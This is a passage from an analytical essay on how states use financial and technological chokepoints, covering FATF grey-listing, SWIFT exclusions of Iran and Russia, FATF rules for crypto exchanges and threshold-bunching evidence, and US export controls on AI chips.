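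A modest effect would fit both this result and Lagarda and Verastegui's. Suppose a country's cross-border bank liabilities equal 50% of its GDP, and listing cuts annual inflows by 2% of GDP, all of it bank lending. After a year, liabilities would be 4% lower than without the listing. Someone studying total liabilities might easily miss this effect, even if it were detectable in new inflows.

Lagarda and Verastegui also find that the fall occurs mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and capital. An average over every listed country can hide this. Listing probably reduces inflows to some countries enough for their finance ministries to notice, but the evidence for large losses across all listed countries is weak.

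### What banks do with the lists

Case-Ruchala and Nance also asked why banks might take little notice of FATF's lists. Their seven interviews, mostly with people at companies that help banks check their customers, gave them reasons to doubt that any single list could move much money. Banks have many lists to consult, from the US Treasury, the European Union, the United Nations and others, and the lists often disagree. Large banks can also buy detailed information about individual customers. A bank that knows who owns a company and where its money comes from learns little more from FATF's opinion of the company's home country.

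They found some support in the standard questionnaire that the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, publishes for checking correspondent banks. Nine of its 107 questions mention FATF, but none is about FATF's lists.

This fits poorly with Lagarda and Verastegui's account of automated systems that respond to every new list. Seven interviews are too few to show how thousands of banks behave, and Lagarda and Verastegui infer banks' behavior from the timing of flows. Both accounts could be right, but for different customers. A global bank with a large, profitable client in a grey-listed country will probably pay for a detailed check. For a small client, the check may cost more than the account earns, so the bank has a reason to rely on the country's rating and close the account. If so, the burden would fall mostly on small firms and small banks, and national totals would hardly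 show it.

A few researchers have suggested that listing might even attract some money, by advertising lax jurisdictions to customers looking for one. Kudrle (2009) studied 38 tax havens and found little systematic sign that listing reduced their share of global finance. If dirty money arrives while legitimate money leaves, the two flows partly cancel out in the statistics, even though the country is worse off.

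### Whether belief in harm is enough

Governments act as if the lists hurt them. They hire consultants to prepare for evaluations and change their laws to avoid being named. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of a blacklisting was like "a gun to the head". Case-Ruchala and Nance call the belief that the lists work a "rational myth". FATF's procedure looks technical and carefully designed, so people act on the assumption that it works, and few check whether it does.

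A belief like this can last a long time. A government that reforms to avoid a listing never learns how much it would have lost, and one that is listed may blame FATF for a fall in investment even though its economy was already in trouble. The inequality depends on the loss a government expects, which it can rarely compare with the actual loss.

But the fear may be more justified than the averages suggest. Countries that depend heavily on foreign banks have the most to lose, so they should be the most eager to reform before FATF lists them. The countries that are listed would then include many that had less to lose, and studies of them would underestimate the threat to the rest. Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that their design avoids this problem because they study the decisions of banks, which are separate from the governments that anticipate a listing. That doesn't seem to answer the problem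 fully, because governments still influence which countries are listed through their reforms.

Belief alone is also likely to work better for some reforms than for others. A government gives up little by passing a law, so a vague fear is enough. But it loses a lot by shutting down a profitable industry, so it has good reason to find out whether other listed countries actually suffered. A club that relies on an exaggerated fear can probably get laws passed nearly everywhere, but will struggle with the havens it most wants to change.

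Because inflows recover slowly after delisting, the threat of listing may be strongest just before FATF carries it out. Lagarda and Verastegui think the recovery is slow because correspondent relationships are costly to rebuild. If listing costs a country 2% of GDP in inflows and leaving the list restores 40–70% of that, a reforming country gets back 0.8–1.4% of GDP. A country for which reform costs as much as losing 1.7% would reform to avoid being listed, but once listed it would have little financial reason to reform.

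### New laws and less crime

Morse finds that FATF's listings significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. This is good evidence that an international body without legal authority can change what parliaments do, whether countries are responding to actual losses or to the fear of them. It is much weaker evidence that the listings reduce terrorists' funding, because a country can make terrorist financing a crime and never prosecute anyone for it.

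Some of the compliance seems to be for show. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial reform that still damage their economies. Private firms that are supposed to screen customers also have their own reasons to ignore warning signs. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do by writing to firms around the world as fictitious customers who should have aroused suspicion. Many firms were willing to serve them, and mentioning FATF's rules made no significant difference. Firms in the largest financial centres were among the least compliant, so the club's monitoring had gaps among its own members.

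FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will take almost six years, puts more weight on whether each country's system works. That is harder to judge from a ten-day visit than whether a law exists. Passing is also harder, because a country needs trained investigators and prosecutors as well as a new statute.

Nobody has a good measure of how much laundering the rules prevent. The GCFFC report acknowledges this and says that the sums confiscated remain small compared with what banks spend on compliance. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern money sent through formal channels and that they did not test whether listing reduces crime. When a grey-listing makes bank transfers slower or more expensive, some customers may switch to informal money dealers or to stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Recorded inflows would then fall, while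 some of the money, including criminal money, kept moving through channels that banks and evaluators find harder to track.

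## SWIFT and exclusion from cross-border payments

FATF leaves each bank to decide whether to drop a customer in a listed country. Governments can also make SWIFT, the network that connects the banks, disconnect many of a country's banks at once. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative near Brussels owned by its users.

SWIFT carries messages about payments but does not move the money. Suppose a Kenyan importer owes a Brazilian exporter $10,000. The importer's bank sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent bank in New York, which deducts $10,000 from the Kenyan bank's account and sends it to the New York bank where the exporter's bank keeps its dollars. The dollars stay in the United States, where the banks adjust account balances according to the messages.

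A country's cross-border payments therefore depend on continuing access to two services, and losing either can stop them. If SWIFT disconnects the country's banks, they may still have dollars in New York but no standard, secure way to send instructions. If American banks close those banks' accounts, as the Kerry Amendment threatened, the messages still arrive but nobody acts on them.

### Why banks converged on one network

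Until the 1970s, banks sent payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own system, which it hoped to sell to others at a profit. Rival banks in Europe and the United States didn't want to depend on a competitor, so they founded SWIFT in 1973. They put it in Belgium to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

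Banks that wanted to avoid depending on one American competitor created SWIFT. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, when it carried its first message. Each new member gave the others one more bank to reach, which made smaller rivals less attractive. In 1997, after SWIFT turned away the French post office, the European Commission ruled that it held a monopoly and had to open its membership, which brought in still more users. It now connects over 11,500 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories, and nearly every bank depends on it.

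*The Political Economy of Global Finance* (Oatley, Winecoff and colleagues, 2013) offers a more general explanation for financial hubs. It treats countries as points in a network and cross-border investments as links between them. A financial centre attracts new links partly through its own qualities, such as sound regulation and a central bank that can lend in a crisis, and partly because it already has many links. Network researchers call this second effect preferential attachment. It occurs because investors want to sell quickly at a fair price, which is easiest where many others are trading.

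In the simplest version, a newcomer's chance of choosing a centre is proportional to the centre's quality multiplied by its existing links. Suppose an old centre has 60 links and a quality of 1, while a challenger has 10 links and a quality of 2. Their scores are 60 and 20, so the newcomer picks the old centre three times out of four, even though the challenger is twice as good. The challenger still catches up slowly, because it gets 25% of new links while holding only 14% of existing ones. If the two were equally good, the challenger's share would on average stay at 14%.

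Oatley and colleagues expect the real change to be more abrupt. Existing investors stay with a hub while its rivals improve, until the mismatch becomes too large and many investors leave at once. If they are right, a hub's traffic is a poor early sign that its position is weakening.

### How concentrated finance is

Oatley and colleagues measured concentration using 2009 data on foreign shares and bonds for 68 countries. They counted a link whenever a country kept more than 7.5% of its foreign holdings in another. The United States received links from 72% of the countries and the United Kingdom from 35%, while the median country received none.

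In the 2008 financial crisis, which started in the United States, investors moved from one kind of dollar asset to another, although many commentators expected the country to lose its central position. Winecoff (2015), in *Structural power and the global financial crisis*, found that American and British prominence in global banking grew after the crisis, while that of continental Europe declined.

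The table gives more recent figures, which cover payments instead of investments. The May 2026 data come from SWIFT's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026), and the October figures come from *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026), a report on SWIFT's data by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Trade finance here means services such as a bank's promise to pay for a shipment.

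| Currency | All SWIFT payments, October | All SWIFT payments, May | Excluding payments within the eurozone, May | Trade finance, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 51.3% | 50.73% | 59.10% | 82.50% |
| Euro | 20.82% | 22.35% | 13.92% | 5.51% |
| Chinese yuan | 2.95% | 2.75% | 2.18% | 7.00% |

A currency's share is only a rough guide to who controls transactions in it. In May, London handled 38% of the immediate-delivery currency trades in yuan that SWIFT recorded, the United States 12%, Hong Kong 11% and mainland China 8%. Much of the trading in the yuan, the dollar's main challenger, therefore takes place under British and American jurisdiction. Hong Kong, however, accounts for three-quarters of yuan payments outside mainland China.

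### Watching the traffic

Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a government can use a hub. It can watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch everyone. It can also use the hub as a chokepoint and cut others off. Either way, the government needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it.

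Their comparison with the internet shows why institutions matter. The United States had jurisdiction over many of the largest internet companies, and its National Security Agency collected vast amounts of data from them. But the government had few legal tools to make those companies cut off other countries, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests. In finance, the Treasury already had an office for enforcing sanctions. The European Union had jurisdiction over SWIFT but no comparable office, and all its members had to agree on sanctions.

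FATF asked SWIFT for access to its records in 1992, hoping to trace illicit money. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that the authorities should ask the banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could legally order SWIFT to hand over data. SWIFT kept a duplicate set of records in Virginia, which made the orders especially hard to resist.

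The Treasury searched the data in secret until newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. Some European politicians objected that it violated privacy, but the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly accepted it as long as the Americans shared what they found. A single government was able to get the records because it had jurisdiction over a data centre, after FATF's request had failed.

This monitoring was also far cheaper than a FATF evaluation, because banks had already produced the records. But its use was narrower: payment messages can connect a known suspect to other people, but they are little help in judging whether a country's police and courts work. Much of the praise for the programme comes from officials who ran it or had agreed to it, and it's hard to check how many plots they would have missed without the data.

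### Cutting off Iran

In 2010, nineteen Iranian banks and twenty-five other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT. An American campaign group began pressing it to drop them, and in February 2012 a Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself. In March the European Union prohibited messaging services for the Iranian banks it had sanctioned. SWIFT disconnected them, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented".

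The United States and the EU also denied Iranian banks access to dollar clearing. *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized* (Farrell and Newman, 2022) reports that Iranian companies found it hard to collect payment for oil and that exports fell dramatically. Iran bartered some oil for tea, zips and bricks. Its foreign minister made lifting the SWIFT ban a priority in talks over the country's nuclear programme, and the 2015 agreement included it.

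Iran's case is probably the best evidence that exclusion from payments can change a government's policy. It is weaker evidence about SWIFT in particular, because Iran lost dollar clearing at the same time and faced other sanctions. Iran would have had a serious problem if oil buyers could not pay in dollars, even if its banks had kept access to SWIFT.

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, while the EU wanted to keep it. By Farrell and Newman's reasoning, the United States might have struggled to use SWIFT against concerted European opposition. But SWIFT again disconnected major Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The banks that run SWIFT also depend on access to dollars, so the United States could put pressure on them wherever SWIFT was based.

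The EU then set up a separate channel for trade with Iran. Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, notes that many European companies left Iran anyway, and that nobody used the channel for trade with other countries. A company with customers in both Iran and the United States had little reason to use the channel, because receiving Iranian money safely would not protect its American business.

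### Cutting off Russian banks

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and others imposed much broader sanctions on a far larger economy. The EU had SWIFT disconnect selected Russian banks, and the United States denied some of them access to dollars. The allies also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves.

Farrell and Newman wrote soon afterwards that Russia's economy was reeling. If the aim was to make Russia withdraw, the sanctions failed, because Russia kept fighting for years. They may have made the war more expensive, but the freeze, the export bans and the disconnections came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The political scientist Thomas Oatley had argued before the invasion that financial sanctions worked against terrorist groups and brought Iran to negotiate, but were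 less effective against stronger states such as Russia.

One possible reason is that the cost of complying, C, differs between cases. It was small for a country that had to pass a money-laundering law, and large but bearable for Iran when it limited its nuclear programme. For a government that has staked its future on a war, C may exceed any loss that exclusion from payments can cause.

Excluding a large economy also costs the club more. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and his companies, including the aluminium producer Rusal. The measures threatened to devastate European carmakers, so the United States eased them in return for a cut in Deripaska's ownership stake.

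### How far the substitutes have grown

Western governments first threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. The search for alternatives began with that threat, according to RIA Novosti. Russia and India now have their own messaging systems, and China runs the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS). BRICS Pay, a project among large emerging economies, is not yet a full replacement for SWIFT, according to Voronoi's *Charted* (2026).

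Hoffman (2026) reports in *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar* that CIPS had record daily volume in August 2026. Its traffic had jumped in the spring, when the Iran war led sanctioned companies to look for a way around the United States. Hoffman describes the gain as apparently permanent but small.

SWIFT's data show no steady shift to the yuan. The yuan's share of payments peaked at 4.74% in 2024 and fell to 2.47% by October 2025, according to Swift's *RMB Tracker* (2025). It recovered to 2.95% a year later. Outside the eurozone's internal payments, the dollar's share rose from 57.70% in October 2025 to 59.10% in May 2026. The yuan has done better in trade finance. bne IntelliNews' *Yuan’s share in global trade finance quadruples to 8% as de-dollarisation continues* attributes most of the yuan's growth to the period since 2022, when the treatment of Russia alarmed central bankers elsewhere.

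But SWIFT's data omit payments made without SWIFT. Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, puts the yuan at 6–7% of global payments once CIPS and banks' internal transfers are included, against 3–4% in SWIFT's data, as reported by Ding (2026), in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*. Pan has an obvious interest in a high number, but the gap still suggests that the US Treasury already can't see a good deal of yuan traffic through SWIFT.

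### Does coercion wear out the hub?

The historian Harold James argues that overuse has replaced overextension as the main danger to a dominant state's power, because a state that often uses its hubs against others will drive them to build alternatives. Stuster doubts that overuse is the main reason alternatives get built, since a rising power such as China would probably build its own networks anyway, and the mere possibility of exclusion gives it a reason to start.

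Network effects also slow any departure from SWIFT. Drezner (2021) points out in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that a country can more easily replace a single trading partner than leave a network that everyone else uses. To replace SWIFT, thousands of banks would have to agree on the same alternative.

That reply seems right about leaving SWIFT but weaker about joining CIPS. A bank can keep using SWIFT for almost everything and pay for a connection to CIPS as insurance. The jump in CIPS traffic during the Iran war suggests that a substitute built this way could carry little traffic for years and still be ready in a crisis.

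Global shares can also mislead about a particular country. In the earlier invented example, the outsider refused to comply once its substitute covered 76% of its access. A payment system that reaches only China would cover very little of world trade, but it could come close to that threshold for a country that trades mostly with China. The United States could then lose its leverage over some of the governments it most wants to influence, even if more than half of SWIFT payments were still in dollars.

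Farrell and Newman think losing allies is more dangerous than losing adversaries. European states are among the few that have some control over important hubs or could credibly build their own. So far Europe has objected to American pressure without doing much to escape it.

### A shared rule or one state's policy

The two exclusions of Iranian banks looked similar from inside SWIFT but had different implications for anyone deciding whether to comply. In 2012 the United States and the EU had the same aim, and Iran could regain access by accepting limits on its nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States removed that access again, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to those limits.

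The simple test in the first section assumed that an outsider who complies keeps its access. Let q be the chance that it loses access anyway. Refusing then costs p × L on average, while complying costs C + q × L, so the outsider complies only if

(p − q) × L > C

The outsider with the 60% substitute complied because it expected to lose 1.0% of GDP by refusing and only 0.6% by complying. Exclusion would cost it 2% of GDP (L). If the chance of being excluded despite complying (q) rises from zero to 0.25, its expected loss from complying rises to 1.1%, and it refuses. The state that controls the hub is as powerful as before, but the outsider has less reason to trust its promise to leave compliant outsiders alone.

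A club that uses a hub to uphold a shared rule can keep q low. Monaco could read its FATF action plan, carry it out and leave the grey list. One member couldn't easily have put Monaco back on the list over an unrelated quarrel, because FATF decides by consensus. A single state, by contrast, can change its aims after an election, and outsiders know this.

The sanctions on Russia fall in between. Many governments took part, but no standing body had published in advance what would lead to a freeze of central bank reserves or how a country could reverse one. A government with no plans to invade another country might still wonder what else could put its reserves at risk. In their 2021 talk *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman suggested international rules on the use of such hubs, comparable to those that states developed for nuclear weapons. Under such rules, the United States would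 have to give up some freedom to act alone, but outsiders would have less reason to pay for a second network.

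## Cryptocurrency and payments that need no bank

SWIFT and the correspondent banks can cut off a country because its cross-border payments have to pass through them, but cryptocurrency payments do not. Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, consists of entries in a blockchain, a public ledger copied on many computers. Each entry shows an amount, a time and the digital keys of the sender and recipient, but no names. Anyone with the secret key to some bitcoin can send it to anyone else without a firm's permission.

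Only the owner has the keys to a self-held wallet, which FATF calls an unhosted wallet, so it is a bit like a safe at home. An exchange is a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money and often keeps its customers' keys. Bitcoin's price swings a lot, so many people prefer stablecoins, whose issuers usually promise to keep each coin worth one dollar.

Two people with self-held wallets can pay each other without going through a hub. Monitoring is still possible because anyone can look up the transfer on the blockchain, but it is hard to find out who owns the keys, and exchanges are often the only firms that know.

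### FATF's rules for exchanges

In October 2018 FATF amended Recommendation 15, one of its standards, to cover cryptocurrency, and in June 2019 it added an interpretive note with the details. Countries have to assess the risks, license or register exchanges and similar firms, supervise them, and punish those that operate without a licence. Countries may also ban such firms. Exchanges have to check who their customers are, at least for transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros or more.

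The note also extended the travel rule, which already applied to bank transfers, to exchanges. If Ana uses an exchange in Lisbon to send bitcoin to Ben's account at an exchange in Seoul, the Lisbon exchange must send both their identities along with the payment. The Seoul exchange can then check Ana's name against sanctions lists.

This works properly only if both exchanges take part. Suppose exchanges that apply the rule handle 80% of the traffic, and each transfer links two exchanges at random. Then both exchanges apply it in 64% of transfers. If Ben uses a self-held wallet instead, there is no firm at his end to receive the information.

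FATF's members promised to put the new standards into law within a year. The latest targeted update (FATF, 2026) combines evaluators' ratings of countries' laws with a survey in which governments report their own progress.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated compliant | 1 of 138 | 1 of 149 |
| Rated largely compliant | 40 of 138 | 51 of 149 |
| Rated partially compliant | 68 of 138 | 64 of 149 |
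| Rated non-compliant | 29 of 138 | 33 of 149 |
| Report having assessed the risks | 124 of 163 | 124 of 145 |
| Report having passed the travel rule | 85 of 117 | 91 of 109 |

The survey percentages make progress look faster than it was. The share of responding governments that had assessed their risks rose from 76% to 86% because fewer governments answered. The number that had done so was 124 in both years. The travel rule figure rose from 73% to 83%, which amounts to six more countries. FATF did not ask about the travel rule in countries that ban crypto firms or have not decided what to do about them, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in its network did not answer the survey.

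Enforcement lags further behind. Of the 91 jurisdictions that have passed the travel rule, 55 (60%) have not issued any findings or taken any action against a firm over it, though the update's summary gives the share as "almost half". Self-reports also look better than outside assessments. In the survey, 95 governments said they require crypto firms to have a licence or register, while evaluators found satisfactory requirements in only 59 of the 149 jurisdictions they assessed.

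The only country with a fully compliant rating is the Bahamas, which FATF blacklisted in 2000. Belgium, a FATF member and the home of SWIFT, has the lowest rating. So FATF membership is a poor guide to which countries have carried out this rule, at least on paper.

Thirty-three jurisdictions now have an outright or partial ban, up from 16 in 2023. A ban is easy to pass, but people can still trade on foreign exchanges, and the government no longer has licensed local firms that could report them. Of the 21 jurisdictions with a complete ban, 16 said they had taken action against illegal operators.

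FATF decided in October 2026 to examine jurisdictions with significant crypto sectors separately, with results due in June and October 2027. It has not named the jurisdictions, according to a Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). FATF's countermeasures against Iran also cover crypto firms.

### Trades of just under $1,000

Evaluators depend heavily on what officials and firms choose to tell them. In a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, Nershi (2021) looked for signs of enforcement in trading data instead. Banks keep their transactions private, but many crypto exchanges publish every trade. Nershi collected trades between ordinary money and Bitcoin or Ethereum from 60 exchanges in July and August 2020. The 23 exchanges with enough trading to analyse were in eight countries.

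An exchange that checks identities for trades of $1,000 or more gives people who want to avoid the check a reason to trade $950 instead. Nershi counted trades in $10 steps from $750 to $1,250 and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the range from $900 to $1,000. The curve estimates how many trades would have fallen in that range if nobody had cared about the threshold. Economists call any surplus over this estimate bunching, and have used the same method to find people who keep their reported income just below a higher tax bracket.

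Suppose the curve predicts 100 trades in each $10 step, or 1,000 in the whole range, and the exchange recorded 1,500. The surplus of 500 equals the number of trades predicted for five steps, so the bunching score is 5. Nershi describes such scores as multiples of the expected number of trades, but under the formula in a later version of the study, a score of 5 means about 50% more trades than expected. The dissertation follows the same procedure, so its scores probably need the same correction, which would not change the ranking of countries.

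| Location of exchanges | Bunching score for Bitcoin trades, 2020 | FATF rating on Recommendation 15 (year) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20.6 | Largely compliant (2020) |
| Japan | 16.6 | Largely compliant (2024) |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | Largely compliant (2022) |
| British Virgin Islands | 1.9 | Largely compliant (2024) |
| Estonia | 1.9 | Largely compliant (2025) |
| United States | No significant bunching | Largely compliant (2020) |

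All six have the same official rating, although their exchanges looked very different. (St Kitts and Nevis, which is missing from FATF's table, scored 11.0.) Nershi concludes that FATF's evaluations miss large differences in enforcement. The comparison is a little unfair to FATF because evaluators were rating laws, and they gave several of the ratings years after the trades took place. But a government or bank relying on the ratings would learn nothing about the differences.

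The bunching seems to be a response to the checks. Nershi found little sign of it below $700 or $1,300, where no rule applied. Extstock, a British exchange, set its threshold at 1,000 euros, and its dollar trades bunched just below $1,125, then worth about 1,000 euros. Nershi also used changes in the exchange rate between ordinary currencies, which shift the threshold for reasons unrelated to crypto. When the threshold dropped below a given quantity of cryptocurrency, trades of that quantity became less common.

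It is less clear that more bunching means weaker enforcement. American exchanges checked every customer at registration, so nobody could avoid a check by trading $950. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) grouped exchanges by what the law required of them. Bunching below the threshold appeared where the law required checks only above it. It did not appear where exchanges had to check everyone, as in the United States and Australia, or did not yet have to check anyone, as in Turkey. Countries with the strictest and the laxest laws can therefore both score zero, and much of the dissertation's ranking may reflect how governments wrote their laws.

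The British Virgin Islands introduced a threshold while Nershi was collecting data. Trades just below it then became more common on exchanges there, but not on unregulated ones. This is good evidence that customers respond to the rule. The rule also requires exchanges to notice when customers do this, and FATF's guidance tells them to treat trades that look designed to avoid reporting as high-risk. Trades kept clustering just below the threshold, so many exchanges apparently applied it and did little else. Some customers may only have wanted privacy, and the result for China comes from a single exchange.

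Nershi's dissertation suggests random checks instead, for example on 5% of transactions up to $500, 15% of those up to $800, half of those up to $1,200 and all larger ones. With a fixed threshold, someone can move $10,000 in eleven trades of about $910 and never face a check. Under the random system, the safest plan would be twenty trades of $500, with a chance of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of escaping every check. The exchange would check few small customers, but splitting up a large sum would become risky.

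### Transfers outside the rules

FATF's rules apply to firms, so even if every exchange complied fully, the rules would not cover transfers between self-held wallets, which involve no firm. Of the 66 governments that gave such transfers a risk rating, 58 called them high-risk. Only 31 of 133 governments collect any data on them. FATF tried to measure the total but could not give a definite figure because data from different companies disagreed too much.

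Some trading platforms also have no obvious operator. In decentralised finance, or DeFi, people trade and lend through programs that run on a blockchain. FATF's standards cover a DeFi arrangement only if someone controls it in practice. FATF has warned that some platforms escape regulation by calling themselves DeFi even though someone controls them, according to PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* (2026). Finding the controller is difficult. Of 142 governments, 132 have not identified any DeFi arrangement on their territory that the standards cover, and only two have licensed one.

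Exchanges can also move to a friendlier country, since they have few physical assets. Within a few years, Binance, one of the largest, claimed to be registered in China, then Japan, Malta, Malaysia and the Cayman Islands. IAI, an Italian research institute, cites evidence from the Bank for International Settlements that national measures do little to restrict cross-border crypto flows and may encourage people to get around the measures.

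### Where crypto becomes ordinary money

An exchange in a country with lax regulation can easily let customers swap one cryptocurrency for another. But it needs a bank to pay them dollars on a large scale, and that bank needs correspondent banks abroad. Nershi argues that FATF's members, especially the United States, the EU and Japan, therefore control access to the most important currencies. She cites an estimate that about 98% of trades between crypto and ordinary money in 2024 involved the dollar, the yen, the South Korean won or the euro. The old hubs still matter because most people who hold crypto eventually want one of those currencies.

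FATF describes offshore exchanges that get round this by opening accounts at licensed exchanges, posing as ordinary customers, and passing their own customers' trades through those accounts. About a third of the governments that answered a question on licensing require at least some offshore exchanges to register if they serve local customers. Governments have responded to exchanges that refuse by issuing public warnings, having their apps removed from app stores and restricting their access to domestic banks.

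FATF also needs outsiders' help. Its members and 31 other jurisdictions account for about 97% of the global crypto market. That is a fairly short list, but the 31 include the Seychelles, the Cayman Islands and Vietnam, any of which could gain business by being lenient.

Stablecoins give governments another point of control, because some issuers can freeze tokens in any wallet, including a self-held one. Nobody can do this with bitcoin. Criminals use stablecoins anyway, presumably because they too want a steady value. According to FATF (2026), most of the illicit activity that investigators identify on blockchains now involves stablecoins.

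One stablecoin issuer froze over $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial conglomerate. FATF reports that the conglomerate laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. The conglomerate responded to the freeze by launching its own dollar-linked stablecoin, which it advertised as impossible to freeze. Governments cannot count on the conglomerate to freeze funds, but they can still punish licensed exchanges that accept its coin.

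When people can pass something on without a gatekeeper, rules can be enforced mainly where they must convert it into something else. This probably applies beyond money, for instance to open-weight AI models, which are easy to copy but need chips to run. Rules at these conversion points have less effect on people who have less need to convert. Suppose a thief has $1 million in stolen bitcoin that no licensed exchange will accept, and an unlicensed broker pays 80 cents on the dollar. The thief loses $200,000 by selling it all to the broker. If the thief can spend half of the bitcoin directly at full value, the loss falls to $100,000. FATF notes that people increasingly use crypto for payments as well as investment, so the need to convert may be shrinking.

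## Export controls on AI chips and rented computing power

Anyone can copy a published AI model, but running it takes chips. Few companies can make the best ones, and governments have licensed exports of physical goods for decades. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. It has since extended the requirement to other countries and to some of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

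An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Because chips differ so much in speed, researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can in theory do as many calculations per second as 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022.

### A handful of firms at each step

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A fabricator uses them to make dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the dies and supply data fast enough for them to calculate without delays. Nvidia and other companies design the chips but pay a fabricator to make them. Cloud companies buy many of the finished chips and rent them out.

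Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, has estimated how far Chinese suppliers trail at most of these steps.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Probably none until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) makes most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
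| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC, with enough in 2026 for about 240,000 Huawei chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD (all American) | Huawei, with less than 4% of Nvidia's output of compute in 2026 |
| Owning the finished chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with 71% of the world's AI compute | Chinese cloud companies, with a small share |

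The ownership figure is for the end of 2025 and comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The same five companies held 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. For comparison, the dollar's share of SWIFT payments is 51%.

Production of nuclear goods is much less concentrated. Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, cites counts of 6 to 59 makers for each nuclear dual-use good (equipment with both civilian and weapons uses). Suppose each maker has a 5% chance of breaking an embargo, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one breaks it is then 5% with one maker, about 26% with 6, and about 95% with 59.

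This advantage is greatest for chipmaking machines. ASML's most advanced models are as big as a bus, few companies can operate them, and they need regular servicing, which ASML can stop providing after a sale. Chips are much harder to track. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million of them in 2026, and a buyer can resell a server without telling anyone, so a government can lose track of the chips even if it knows every company that makes them.

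No country contains the whole AI chip supply chain. The United States deals with this partly by claiming authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It also tries to persuade its allies to cooperate, most recently through Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

### Changing the rules, 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, issued rules in October 2022 on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rules covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips that exchanged data more slowly, much as the cryptocurrency customers made $950 trades to stay under a $1,000 limit. In October 2023 the bureau changed its criteria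 to cover those versions too.

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a far broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It offered exceptions to countries and companies that met its conditions. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that restricting everyone first gave the bureau leverage to make data centre operators track their chips around the world and report on them. Cloud companies that wanted the most favourable licence also had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a change from "a simple line drawn around China" to a system that also dictated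 where buyers could use chips and how they had to secure them.

Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, so governments that had not acted on it were no worse off for waiting.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China easier by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, a seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers also had to check the identities of remote users, to keep out anyone the United States had barred. The bureau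 was relying on Chinese companies to enforce an American restriction against other Chinese organisations, which they had little reason to do well.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could legally rent them abroad, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not apply its export rules to computing power provided over a network. BIS reached this conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

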